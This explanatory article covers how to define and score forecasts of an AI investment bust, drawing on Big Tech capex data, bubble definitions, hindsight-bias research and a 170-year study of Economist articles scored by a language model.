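# How to score forecasts of an AI investment bust

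## What an AI investment bust would be

An AI investment bust would be a sharp end to the boom in spending on artificial intelligence that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of the money goes into data centres, the chips inside them and the equipment that powers them. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. Four American companies do much of the buying: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Many investors and economists have warned that the boom will end badly, but "bust" can refer to several different events, and a forecast of one does not cover the others.

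### The size of the boom

The four companies spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In February, they planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies*). By the end of October, Fitzgerald (2026, *Follow the CAPEX*) estimated from the companies' latest results that the plans had grown to between $720 billion and $740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon alone planned to raise its capex from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). AI shares fell that autumn even though planned spending had risen.

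In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) added SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, and reached a total of up to $828 billion for five companies.

Much of the worry concerns free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. The table shows, in billions of dollars, capex from Fitzgerald and free cash flow from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

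| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

SpaceX's free cash flow was negative too. The software company Oracle also had negative free cash flow, which began before the others' and which it expects to end in 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*).

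This does not mean that the companies are running out of money. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, 29% more than a year before, but its spending on property and equipment rose faster. Alphabet's quarter included a European Union fine and a stock of chip systems for sale. Meta held over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). But Fitzgerald put the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders over twelve months at $62 billion, down 70% in a year.

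The companies have also committed to years of further spending. Stanciuc cited a Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including $1.3 trillion for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The total is hard to interpret because it mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, each company reports its commitments differently, and some of the money is unrelated to data centres. Amazon and Alphabet both told investors to expect a marked increase in capex in 2027, while Meta put off giving guidance. Fitzgerald thinks combined capex of a trillion dollars is likely that year.

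### What people mean by a bubble

Most people who expect a bust say that AI is in a bubble. Economists use that word for at least three different things.

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, strictly defined a bubble in his prize lecture as an irrational, strong rise in price that implies a predictable, strong fall. Share prices fall by a third or more every so often, but under Fama's definition such a fall marks the end of a bubble only if someone could have predicted it with a method that also works in other cases. Fama doubted that anyone had shown that stock market falls can be predicted this way.

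Robert Shiller, who shared the same prize, defined a bubble by how it spreads. News of rising prices makes investors enthusiastic, and they pass on their enthusiasm along with stories that might justify the prices. More people then buy despite their doubts about what the asset is worth, partly because they envy those who have already gained. This definition includes no timescale, and such a bubble may last for years, so a person can believe that AI shares are in one without having a particular expectation for next year.

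The third meaning is overinvestment in a technology that works. Companies build more capacity than customers will pay for in time to cover the cost. Looking for a precedent for the 2026 spending plans, Bloomberg's reporters went back to the telecommunications bubble of the 1990s and perhaps the American railways of the 19th century (reprinted in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The railways and telecommunications networks worked, but many of their investors lost money. Companies can overbuild together even when each is acting rationally, because each may fear being left short of capacity.

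Overinvestment shows up in company accounts, and share prices are a poor guide to it. An AI practitioner whom 王 interviewed judges investment by whether future revenue growth can cover depreciation, running costs, financing and the next round of hardware. Railway owners could wait decades for traffic, but much of what companies are buying in the AI boom ages too fast for that. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment, to which it assigns a useful life of six years.

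Customers are buying so far, with third-quarter revenue up 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. It is harder to judge how much of this demand would survive a downturn, because some of it comes from AI developers that depend on money from investors. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft reported that its backlog of contracted commercial revenue had grown 84% in a year, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. It also said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than the developers of frontier models. Both figures are relevant to whether companies have overinvested, but they don't help much in answering Fama's question or Shiller's.

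### Four events that go by one name

"Bust" is as loose a word as "bubble", and it is worth splitting into four.

- A share-price crash is a large fall in the price of AI-related shares from their peak.
- A spending collapse is a large and lasting fall in AI capex from its peak.
- In a funding squeeze, lenders and shareholders stop supplying money on terms that AI companies can accept.
- A technological disappointment comes when AI systems stop improving, or prove worth much less to their users than the builders of the data centres had assumed.

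A forecast of any of these needs a size and a period before anyone can check it. And any of them can happen alone.

Meta had something like a share-price crash without a spending collapse in 2022, when its shares lost almost two thirds of their value while it raised capital spending from about $19 billion to about $32 billion. In 2023, it cut capital spending by roughly an eighth, and its shares nearly tripled.

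A cut of an eighth is not a collapse, but a larger cut could happen even while the technology is doing well. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If gains of that size exceeded the growth in use, companies could cut their chip orders deeply while the models kept working, and shareholders might well welcome the cuts.

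A funding squeeze might affect Oracle first. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Oracle's capex reached 174% of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year and that its credit rating was one notch above junk. Oracle planned to raise between $45 billion and $50 billion to keep building. If bond buyers refused to lend to it, it would have to slow down. Microsoft, which still has cash left over after its capex, could continue building, and total capex might hardly change.

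AI technology can disappoint without causing an investment bust. IBM spent much of the 2010s promoting its Watson system as a tool for treating cancer, but doctors found it less useful than IBM had promised, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business. Spending on AI elsewhere kept rising. A disappointment across the whole industry would matter far more, but even then signed orders and leases could keep capex high for some time.

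Any of the four can happen without the others, but they are not independent. Phillips argued that the boom depends on capital markets remaining willing to fund it, which is why a fall in share prices matters to data-centre builders as well as shareholders. Amazon's operations, for example, brought in $168.3 billion over twelve months, which would cover about three quarters of its $220 billion capex plan for 2026. The rest has to come from savings, lenders or shareholders. A lasting funding squeeze would therefore probably reduce Amazon's spending, though nobody can tell from its accounts how long that would take. A forecaster who thinks a share-price crash is likely still has to estimate separately how likely spending would be to collapse afterwards.

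### Probabilities, base rates and resolution criteria

A probability forecast gives the chance that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as a 20% chance that the four companies' combined capex falls by a third before the end of 2028. Of the many events to which a good forecaster gives a 20% chance, about one in five happens, so a single outcome proves little. If capex did fall by a third, that would not refute the 20% forecast, though a 60% forecast would have done better. Evaluators therefore judge many forecasts together, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

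A base rate is how often an event happened in comparable past cases. If a spending collapse had followed eight of twenty earlier investment booms, to use invented numbers, the base rate would be 40%, and a forecaster would start there before adjusting for whatever is special about AI. The rate depends on which booms are counted as comparable. Someone who picks railways and 1990s telecoms has picked booms that are famous because they collapsed. Booms that levelled off quietly are easier to forget, and including them lowers the rate.

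Resolution criteria are rules, set in advance, for which observations resolve a forecast question as yes or no. For a question about a fall in capex, they would specify whose capex counts, which document supplies the figure, how far capex must fall, for how long, and by when.

People using different definitions of capex could answer the same forecasting question differently. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. As a result, more of its future data-centre leases will be operating leases, which Microsoft excludes from capex, rather than finance leases, which it includes. Microsoft set its expected capex for 2026 at about $175 billion to reflect the change, and told analysts that its investment plans were otherwise the same. Part of any later fall in its reported capex could come from this accounting change. Definitions also differ between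 companies. Amazon's $220 billion is a figure for cash capex, while Meta's forecast includes the principal it pays on finance leases, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) noted.

### No date, no threshold, no record of misses

People who forecast a bust, or rule one out, tend to fool themselves in the same few ways. One is leaving out the date. The research firm Gartner has warned, in Stanciuc's summary, that much of the AI spending may never pay off. That wording gives no date, so no outcome in 2028 or 2035 could prove it wrong. Optimists also leave out dates or give very loose ones. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company's cloud business to reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years, which is a wide range. But he has also forecast that its revenue can grow by more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028, which anyone will be able to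 check by early 2029.

Other forecasts give a date but no threshold, so almost any bad news could count as a bust. In Fitzgerald's tally, the top of the four companies' planned spending range slipped from $745 billion in July to $740 billion in October. Someone expecting a spending collapse could call that the first cut. The drop came from Microsoft, whose capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion against a forecast of more than $50 billion, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Microsoft said outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Large sums can also mislead. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, which sounds like a crash, but the broader Nasdaq fell 2.9% that day. Without a threshold, an optimist could also describe a 40% fall as a healthy correction.

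The last habit is remembering a forecaster's hits and forgetting the misses. Suppose that a share-price crash has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. Someone who predicts one every January for ten years has about a 65% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even with no insight. After the crash, newspapers will credit that person with foreseeing it. Someone who predicts every January that there will be no crash can expect to be right in nine years out of ten, also without any insight. To distinguish either of them from a skilled forecaster, readers need a full list of their predictions, including the wrong ones.

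## Turning a vague prediction into a claim that can be checked

A full list of someone's predictions helps only if readers can tell which came true. They can't with many bubble calls (public statements that an asset or industry is in a bubble or about to crash), because the wording often fits several quite different outcomes. People then decide what the call meant after they know what happened, which is known as retrofitting. Forecasters do this to their own predictions, and journalists and admirers do it for them, often without noticing. People can retrofit optimistic predictions just as easily.

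### How a loose prediction comes out right

A forecast without a deadline can be almost certain to come true. In a 2024 note reported by Business Insider, Neil Shearing, chief economist at the research firm Capital Economics, wrote that the AI bubble would probably inflate further before it burst, and added, "And burst it will." Share prices fall by a third every so often, so he is nearly certain to be right eventually, whatever happens to AI.

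Capital Economics has put dates on other forecasts, so readers can see when it moves a deadline. The firm first expected the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to peak at 6,500 in 2025 and the bubble to burst in 2026, according to Arabian Business' *AI-driven stock bubble to burst in 2026, report finds*. The index passed 6,500 in 2025 and kept rising. The firm then forecast that the index would reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, as interactive investor's *Five macro themes tipped to shape markets in 2026* reported. By February 2026 it expected the burst in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Changing a forecast on new evidence is sensible, and many forecasters give no dates. But if shares crash in 2027, it would be a mistake to credit the firm with one long, correct warning, because it made separate forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and at most one of them can be right.

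A forecaster who predicts a "correction" without defining it can also choose the definition after seeing how far the market falls. In September 2026, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* defined a correction as a fall of at least 20% from the latest high. Two months later, Munchau (2026), in *What the AI doomsters get wrong*, called a 4.8% fall in the Nasdaq index "a correction, not a crash". Brokers commonly use a threshold of 10%.

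"Burst" is harder to check, because people don't agree on what to measure. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that John Higgins of Capital Economics said in March 2026 there was an argument that the AI bubble had already burst. He meant that technology shares had become cheaper relative to the companies' earnings. He was more worried about a second bubble, in the earnings themselves. In September he placed AI in the late stages of a bubble, and his firm's best guess was that it would begin to burst in 2027. These views are consistent if you keep track of which bubble he means, but someone could quote him selectively to show either that he thought the bubble had burst or that he thought it hadn't.

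People also apply the probability of one event to another. Economists at Cambridge and London Business School estimated a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble as of September 2026. Wilkins (2026) reported that estimate under the headline *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, but the bubble bursting is a different event with a different probability.

For AI investment, the most important mistake to avoid is counting a crash in share prices as a collapse in spending. Vicky Redwood, another economist at Capital Economics, forecasts the two separately. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports her forecast that the S&P 500 will end 2027 about 17% below its October 2026 peak. She expects AI investment to keep growing in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028, without an abrupt collapse. A 17% fall in share prices would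 therefore confirm only the share-price part of her forecast. Optimists make a similar mistake when they answer a warning about prices by praising the technology. Munchau's article moves from the fall in AI shares to a media app that he built overnight with ChatGPT and Claude, but the app is weak evidence of what the shares are worth.

A prediction can also get the right outcome for the wrong reason. In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, Storm (2025) argued that the industry had reached "peak GenAI", meaning that bigger models and more data centres would bring rapidly shrinking returns, and that the bubble was about to burst as a result. The models have improved greatly since then, and Munchau notes that ChatGPT is now brilliant at solving open problems in mathematics. If AI shares crash in 2027 because of an oil shock or more expensive credit, Storm will have been right about the crash,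 but it won't support his explanation.

In the first three months of 2026, the software companies Salesforce and ServiceNow each lost about 30% of their value. Rogelberg reported that investors were selling software shares because they feared AI agents would replace the software. A careless scorer could count those falls towards Storm's warning, even though the sellers had a much higher opinion of AI's abilities than he did.

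Finally, forecasters leave out their misses when they describe their record. Capital Economics wrote in the description of an episode of its podcast, *The Weekly Briefing*, that its markets team had been more optimistic than most about the AI rally for three years and that this view had been "borne out by events". That's fair about the rise in prices, but the firm had also forecast that the bubble would burst in 2026, and in early November the S&P 500 was only about 6% below its peak, according to Redwood's figures.

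### What people remember having predicted

Retrofitting doesn't require dishonesty, because people misremember their own forecasts. The classic experiment is in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; journal article, 1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the two psychologists asked Israeli students for the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the students, without warning, to recall their probabilities or reconstruct any they had forgotten. Then they asked which of the events had happened.

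The main analysis covers 116 students. For events they believed had happened, 74% of the students whose errors leaned one way or the other remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Chance alone would produce about 50%. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

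Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers. By that line, someone who gave an event a 50% chance would remember, after it happened, having given it about 72%. Scoring the remembered forecast instead of the original would improve the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.08, where lower is better. After an AI crash, pessimists would probably remember being surer of it than they were, and optimists would probably remember seeing more risk than they did.

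Trying to ignore an outcome doesn't remove its influence on judgment. In an earlier experiment that Fischhoff and Beyth describe, people who knew how events had turned out tried to answer as if they didn't. They still gave higher probabilities to the events that had happened than people who didn't know the outcome. Someone grading an old prediction of a bubble in good faith faces the same difficulty.

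### How people read "likely"

Many forecasters use words instead of numbers, and readers disagree widely about what the words mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

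Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, later described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to sentences that were identical except for the phrase expressing probability. The officers agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most of the other phrases. Official definitions don't fully solve the problem. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) showed volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Even with the definitions in front of them, volunteers tended to put "very likely" well below 90%.

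The wording can also change within a single article. In October 2026, Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard published a forecast of an AI crash. *AI崩盘终极推演*, 董's report on the forecast for a Chinese financial site, says in its headline that the bubble might (可能) burst in early 2028 and in its text that the boom will very likely (极有可能) end then. If a grader reads the headline as 30% and the text as 90%, and early 2028 passes without a crash, the headline scores 0.09 and the text 0.81.

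"Could" is the hardest word to grade because it is compatible with any probability above zero, so a forecast that something could happen is not wrong even if it never happens.

### "Wrong only on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He also recorded how the experts explained their wrong forecasts. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists three of their defences: they were wrong only about the timing, they were almost right, or they were unlucky. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for instance, argued that the failed coup of August 1991 had nearly saved it.

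Any of these defences may be true in a given case. A pessimist whose crash comes a year late did understand something, and an optimist may be right that only a war stopped AI shares from rising. Tetlock distrusted the defences because experts who had been wrong often said they had almost been right, but those who had been right seldom said they had almost been wrong. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), he found that experts who strongly preferred simple theories and firm conclusions were more overconfident and clung more to their old beliefs.

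Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. Before an event, he asked them how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the world were correct, and how likely if a rival view were. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives how far an expert surprised by the outcome should shift. According to Collins's notes on the book *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, shifted about 59% of that amount, while the hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, shifted 19%. A hedgehog who should have cut confidence in a theory by 20 percentage points would typically have cut it by about four. The notes add that many experts recalled having given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, so Fischhoff and Beyth's result isn't limited to students.

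Vague wording makes a failed forecast easier to defend. After the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to zero in 2008, a group of conservative economists and commentators warned of inflation in an open letter. Inflation stayed low for years. When Bloomberg asked the signatories about it, none admitted a mistake, according to Macmillan Learning. The historian Niall Ferguson, who had signed, pointed out that they had warned only of a risk and had given no date. For the same reasons, the letter could not have earned credit as a forecast if inflation had arrived.

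### A procedure for coding old statements

The remedy is to decide what a statement means before looking at the outcome. The procedure below is a proposed way to do that when the author left the meaning open. Each step addresses one of the problems above.

1. Save the dated original, together with the sentences around it. Headlines and second-hand summaries often change the event or the probability.
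2. Write down the event, the threshold, the deadline and the probability. Where the author gave none, write "none". If the author gave a cause, record it separately, so that a right outcome doesn't automatically confirm it.
3. For every gap, list the readings that a reasonable person could have held on the day of publication. "Soon" might mean six months, one year or two. Do this before looking up any outcomes.
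4. Have two judges do the second and third steps separately, from a copy that hides the author and the outlet. Where they disagree, keep both readings.
5. Look up the outcomes, give each reading a Brier score and report the lowest and highest scores. Leave a reading open if its deadline hasn't arrived.

Retrofitting amounts to reporting only the lowest of these scores. It also inflates the number of hits. If a statement has four independent readings, each with a 20% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). Real readings overlap, so the figure will usually be lower, but being able to choose among them still improves the forecaster's odds.

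Hindsight can bias this procedure. Judges will recognise famous statements, and those who have lived through 2026 can't forget what happened, so it is best to code a statement within days of its publication. A hostile judge could also widen the range by adding implausible readings. One test is whether the author would have objected to a reading at the time. If the range without such readings still runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the statement gets neither credit nor blame.

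### Real statements, coded

The procedure can be applied to Storm's sentence and to others from both camps. One is a question that someone submitted to a forecasting platform in March 2025, *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025). Another comes from Keith McCullough, founder of the research firm Hedgeye, whose views *AI bubble is already bursting* (Park, 2026) reported in October 2026. On the optimistic side, *S&P could hit 9,000 by end of 2026* (Axios, 2025) reports that the research firm Evercore ISI told clients in October 2025 not to fear a fall in share prices.

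| Statement | Event | Threshold | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, September 2025 | AI bubble bursts | none | "about to" | none; stated as fact |
| RAND question, March 2025 | AI bubble bursts | 30% fall in "relevant equities" | November 2026 | 50% (starting value) |
| McCullough, October 2026 | AI bubble "already bursting" | none | already under way | none; stated as fact |
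| McCullough, October 2026 | US growth slows from nearly 4% | 1% | nine months | "could" |
| Perkins, October 2026 | share-price crash | S&P 500 down 30%, technology shares down 40% | early 2028 | "might" or "very likely" |
| Evercore ISI, October 2025 | no bear market starts | none | "near-term" | none; stated as fact |
| Evercore ISI, October 2025 | S&P 500 rises | 9,000 | end of 2026 | 30% |
| Munchau, November 2026 | "a correction, not a crash" | none | none | none; stated as fact |

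Storm's "about to" could reasonably mean three months or a year. A judge should probably allow two years as well, because he also wrote that it remained to be seen how long investors would prop up the high valuations. The event could be a share-price crash, a spending collapse or, since he included the wider American economy in the bubble, a recession. A year after publication, the S&P 500 was close to the record it set in early October 2026. By Ma's account, the largest data-centre companies were on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026, double the previous year. So if a burst means that the index is 20% lower after a year, or that spending has fallen by a third, the bubble had not burst by then.

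Storm gave no number, but he stated the burst as a fact, which a judge might read as a probability anywhere from 80% to 99%. That gives a Brier score between 0.64 and 0.98 on those one-year readings, where 1 is the worst possible. The two-year readings stay open until September 2027. Anyone coding the sentence in December 2026 already knows the first year's outcomes, so these scores illustrate the method and aren't a fair grade of his forecast.

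The RAND question is more specific, with a threshold and a date, but it omits the price from which to measure the 30% fall. In early April 2025, less than a month after the question's start date, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed about 37% below their January high but only about 16% below their price on the start date. If Nvidia stands for the "relevant equities", the answer is yes when measured from the high and no when measured from the start date. Someone who had forecast a 10% chance would score 0.81 if the answer is yes and 0.01 if it is no. Few people would now say that the AI bubble burst that April. By September 2025, Storm noted, Nvidia's market value had passed $4 trillion, the highest in history for a listed company.

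The question also names Anthropic as one of the equities, but its shares didn't trade on any exchange, so there was no daily price to check. The question was set to close in November 2025, a year before the date it asks about. Its author warned that a burst might not be clear for six to twelve months, but would be "clear and unmistakeable after the fact". Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment is a reason to distrust that assurance. Once people know what happened, they more easily believe they saw it coming, so a past burst feels unmistakable even if nobody could have agreed on it in advance.

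Park quoted a social-media post in which the interviewer summarised what McCullough had told him, so a coder should check the interview before treating "already bursting" as McCullough's words. The post's evidence is that some of the most speculative stocks had fallen about 75% from their peaks, but a few speculative stocks do that in almost any year, including years when the market as a whole does well. McCullough's remark that American growth could slow to 1% is far easier to check. Once a judge has chosen between growth over the latest quarter and growth over the past year, the data available by late July 2027 will settle whether it happened. The remark still can't get a Brier score, because "could" gives no probability.

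Perkins made more checkable predictions than any of the other pessimists. He expects falls of 30% in the S&P 500 and 40% in technology shares, the loss of about 800,000 jobs connected with building data centres, and $125 billion to $190 billion in credit losses. Some of these predictions may turn out right and others wrong, so a scorer needs to decide now whether to grade them separately.

The optimists' statements have the same faults. Evercore ISI called near-term volatility "a buying opportunity, not the start of a bear market" without saying when the near term would end. If shares had dropped by a quarter eighteen months later, the firm could have called that a separate event. The firm also gave the S&P 500 a 30% chance of reaching 9,000. That forecast can be scored, though the firm didn't say whether touching 9,000 for a day would count. If the index doesn't reach 9,000, the forecast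 gets a Brier score of 0.09.

Munchau wrote that a real crash would look very different, but he gave no threshold for one. He reassured readers that the Nasdaq was still up substantially over five years, which would also be true in many real crashes. An index that doubles and then loses 40% is still 20% above where it started.

Forecasts about the technology need the same treatment. Storm collected several from AI's promoters. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human, probably by 2025 and by 2026 at the latest, but he gave no test for it. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months. Storm judged in September that this wasn't happening. Amodei later maintained that it had come true inside Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Two judges reading the March statement might well have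 listed both the world's code and Anthropic's code as possible meanings. The forecast would then receive a range of scores, and neither Storm nor Amodei could choose the one he preferred.

### What vague warnings are good for

Nobody knows when a boom will end, but a forecaster can express that uncertainty in numbers that anyone can score. To use invented figures, someone might put the chance of a spending collapse at 10% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2031. A forecaster who gives probabilities like these avoids making up a single date, which some would consider less honest than giving no date.

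A stronger defence is that vague warnings can be informative together even when no single one is. The study behind Wilkins's headline tries to show this using about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist*. A language model found substantive discussion of financial markets in about 468,000 of them and scored these for signs of speculation. The study found that financial writers warn far too often, but that a bubble was much more likely when warnings rose well above their usual level. Its index put the probability of a bubble at 94% before the dot-com crash and 97% in September 2026.

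This is decent evidence that the amount of worry is informative, because the researchers turned the warnings into a number and compared it with its past values. Judging the index would also require knowing how often it rose that high without a crash afterwards. The index estimates whether AI is in a bubble but doesn't predict when any bubble would burst.

A single vague warning can also help people decide where to look. Storm pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle without having the money, and that Oracle would have to build the data centres before it was paid. By the following summer, Oracle's credit rating was one notch above junk. A lender who had read Storm's paper would have had good reason to study Oracle's accounts, even without a date for the bust. But the lender still shouldn't count "about to burst" as a correct forecast.

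## How often bubble calls came true, and how long they took

In November 2026, Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge released a study comparing how often financial writers at one magazine warned of a crash over 170 years with how often crashes came. The same economists also estimated a 97% probability of an AI bubble. Their study covers warnings made in good times and bad, which is rare, because most records of bubble calls start from a crash and look back for someone who predicted it.

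### 170 years of *The Economist*

The articles from *The Economist* date from 1843 to 2013. According to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, the language model scored them for talk of excessive speculation, worries about valuations, regulators' warnings and investors' enthusiasm. The researchers also estimated the articles' implied chance of a major market collapse within six months.

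In *Business journalists and bubbles*, Roush (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* column that puts the average implied chance at about 20%, roughly four times the historical frequency. The implied chance never fell below 12%, and some warning of a bubble appeared in every month of the period. *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the actual frequency as 5.7%.

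That is a poor record. Always forecasting 20% for an event that happens 5.7% of the time gives an average Brier score of 0.074, which is worse than the 0.054 from always forecasting the historical frequency of 5.7%. The magazine's true score would differ, because its implied probability moved up and down. The 20% is also uncertain, because a language model inferred it from the journalists' prose, and readers disagree a good deal about what words like "likely" mean. Even after a steep boom, a crash within months is uncommon. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, found that stock markets that had doubled in a single year halved in the next one only 6.9% of the time.

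The researchers then tested whether the warnings get louder at the right times. They combined the scores into an index and tried it on 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the British railway mania of the 1840s, the dot-com bubble and the housing boom before 2008. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports that the index was higher during a bubble than in a normal month in 74% of comparisons, and in 94% for the dot-com bubble. Random numbers would manage 50%. (Wilkins gave the 94% as the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash, but it appears to be this share of comparisons.)

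An index with a figure of 74% can still give many false alarms. As a made-up example, suppose that markets are in a bubble one month in ten, and that the index readings for bubble months and normal months form two overlapping bell curves. An alarm set to catch half of the bubble months would also go off in about 18% of the normal months. Because normal months are nine times as common, about three in four alarms would be false.

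The test may also make the index look more accurate than it is. The 22 episodes were chosen because people already call them bubbles, usually because prices collapsed. And when a language model scores an 1845 article on railway shares, its training data probably includes texts describing what happened to them afterwards, so hindsight may bias its scores much as it biased Fischhoff and Beyth's students. Bybee (2023) does provide some independent support for the index. It used language models to generate economic expectations from 120 years of news, and found that after a run-up in an industry's share prices, a crash was more likely if the industry was more exposed to the resulting measure of sentiment.

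High readings of the *Economist* index have also preceded lower Nasdaq returns over the following one to two years, according to Techkoll. 中财网 reports that the index cuts the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's 12-month return by 11%. That would be a respectable gain, given how hard share returns are to predict, but most of the error would remain.

### Why one model gives 97% and two give about 40%

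The researchers converted the scores into a probability with three models that weight them differently. The 97% comes from a dynamic factor model, which estimates one hidden quantity from many measurements that move together. In this kind of model, a simultaneous rise in worries about valuations and talk of speculation is strong evidence that the hidden quantity has risen too. The model gave 92% at the dot-com peak in 2000. The other two models give about 40% for September 2026, which is also very high by historical standards.

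The three models give estimates from 40% to 97% because they use different methods, and most headlines used the highest number. Sputnik was more careful and called 97% the most pessimistic case. A reader with no reason to prefer one model could average the three and get 59%.

The archive ends in 2013, so the researchers had to extend the index by thirteen years to reach September 2026. No crash on the scale of 2000 or 2008 happened in those years, so the extension can't be checked against one. Sputnik also reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40% to 50%. The strength of that evidence depends on how many separate times the index rose that high, which can't be many, and on how long each crash took to arrive.

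None of these percentages can get a Brier score, because "AI is in a bubble" is not tied to a specific event or date. People will say the bubble was real if AI shares halve in 2027, but the same people can say it is still growing if shares double. In their London Business School article *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, Grotteria and Othen (2026) still told business leaders to prepare for a crash.

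A forecast with a date can give a very different probability. On 10 October, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026 at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Someone could consistently believe both the 6% and the 97%.

Asked whether AI was in a bubble, Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, said "not yet" in January 2026 and gave a 70% chance in November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). One of his reasons was that well-informed investors were getting out of shares. Readers can see when he changed his mind and why, which is more than most people who call bubbles offer, but nothing that happens in 2027 will show whether 70% was a good estimate.

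### Greenspan and Shiller in 1996

In the most famous bubble call of the past few decades, Alan Greenspan, chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked how anyone would know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. He asked this in a speech on the evening of 5 December 1996, two days after Robert Shiller and his co-author John Campbell had told the Fed's board that shares were very expensive compared with past earnings. People now often say that Greenspan or Shiller predicted the dot-com crash.

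Whether the warnings were right depends on how you interpret them. The S&P 500 closed at 744 on the day of Greenspan's speech and peaked at 1,527 on 24 March 2000, so an investor who sold because of it missed a gain of 105%, as Endowus' *The trouble with calling market bubbles* (2026) notes. In the crash, the index fell to 777 on 9 October 2002, still 4% above its level on the day of the speech. It recovered, then fell to 677 on 9 March 2009 in the financial crisis, 9% below that level.

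| Reading | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shares will fall soon | S&P 500 lower after two years | Wrong: up about 58% |
| Shares will crash one day | Fall of a third from any later peak | Right: down 49% by October 2002 |
| Buyers will be able to buy more cheaply after the crash | S&P 500 below 744 | Narrowly wrong in 2002, right in 2009 |
| The same, for technology shares | Nasdaq below its level of about 1,300 | Right in 2002 (1,114) |
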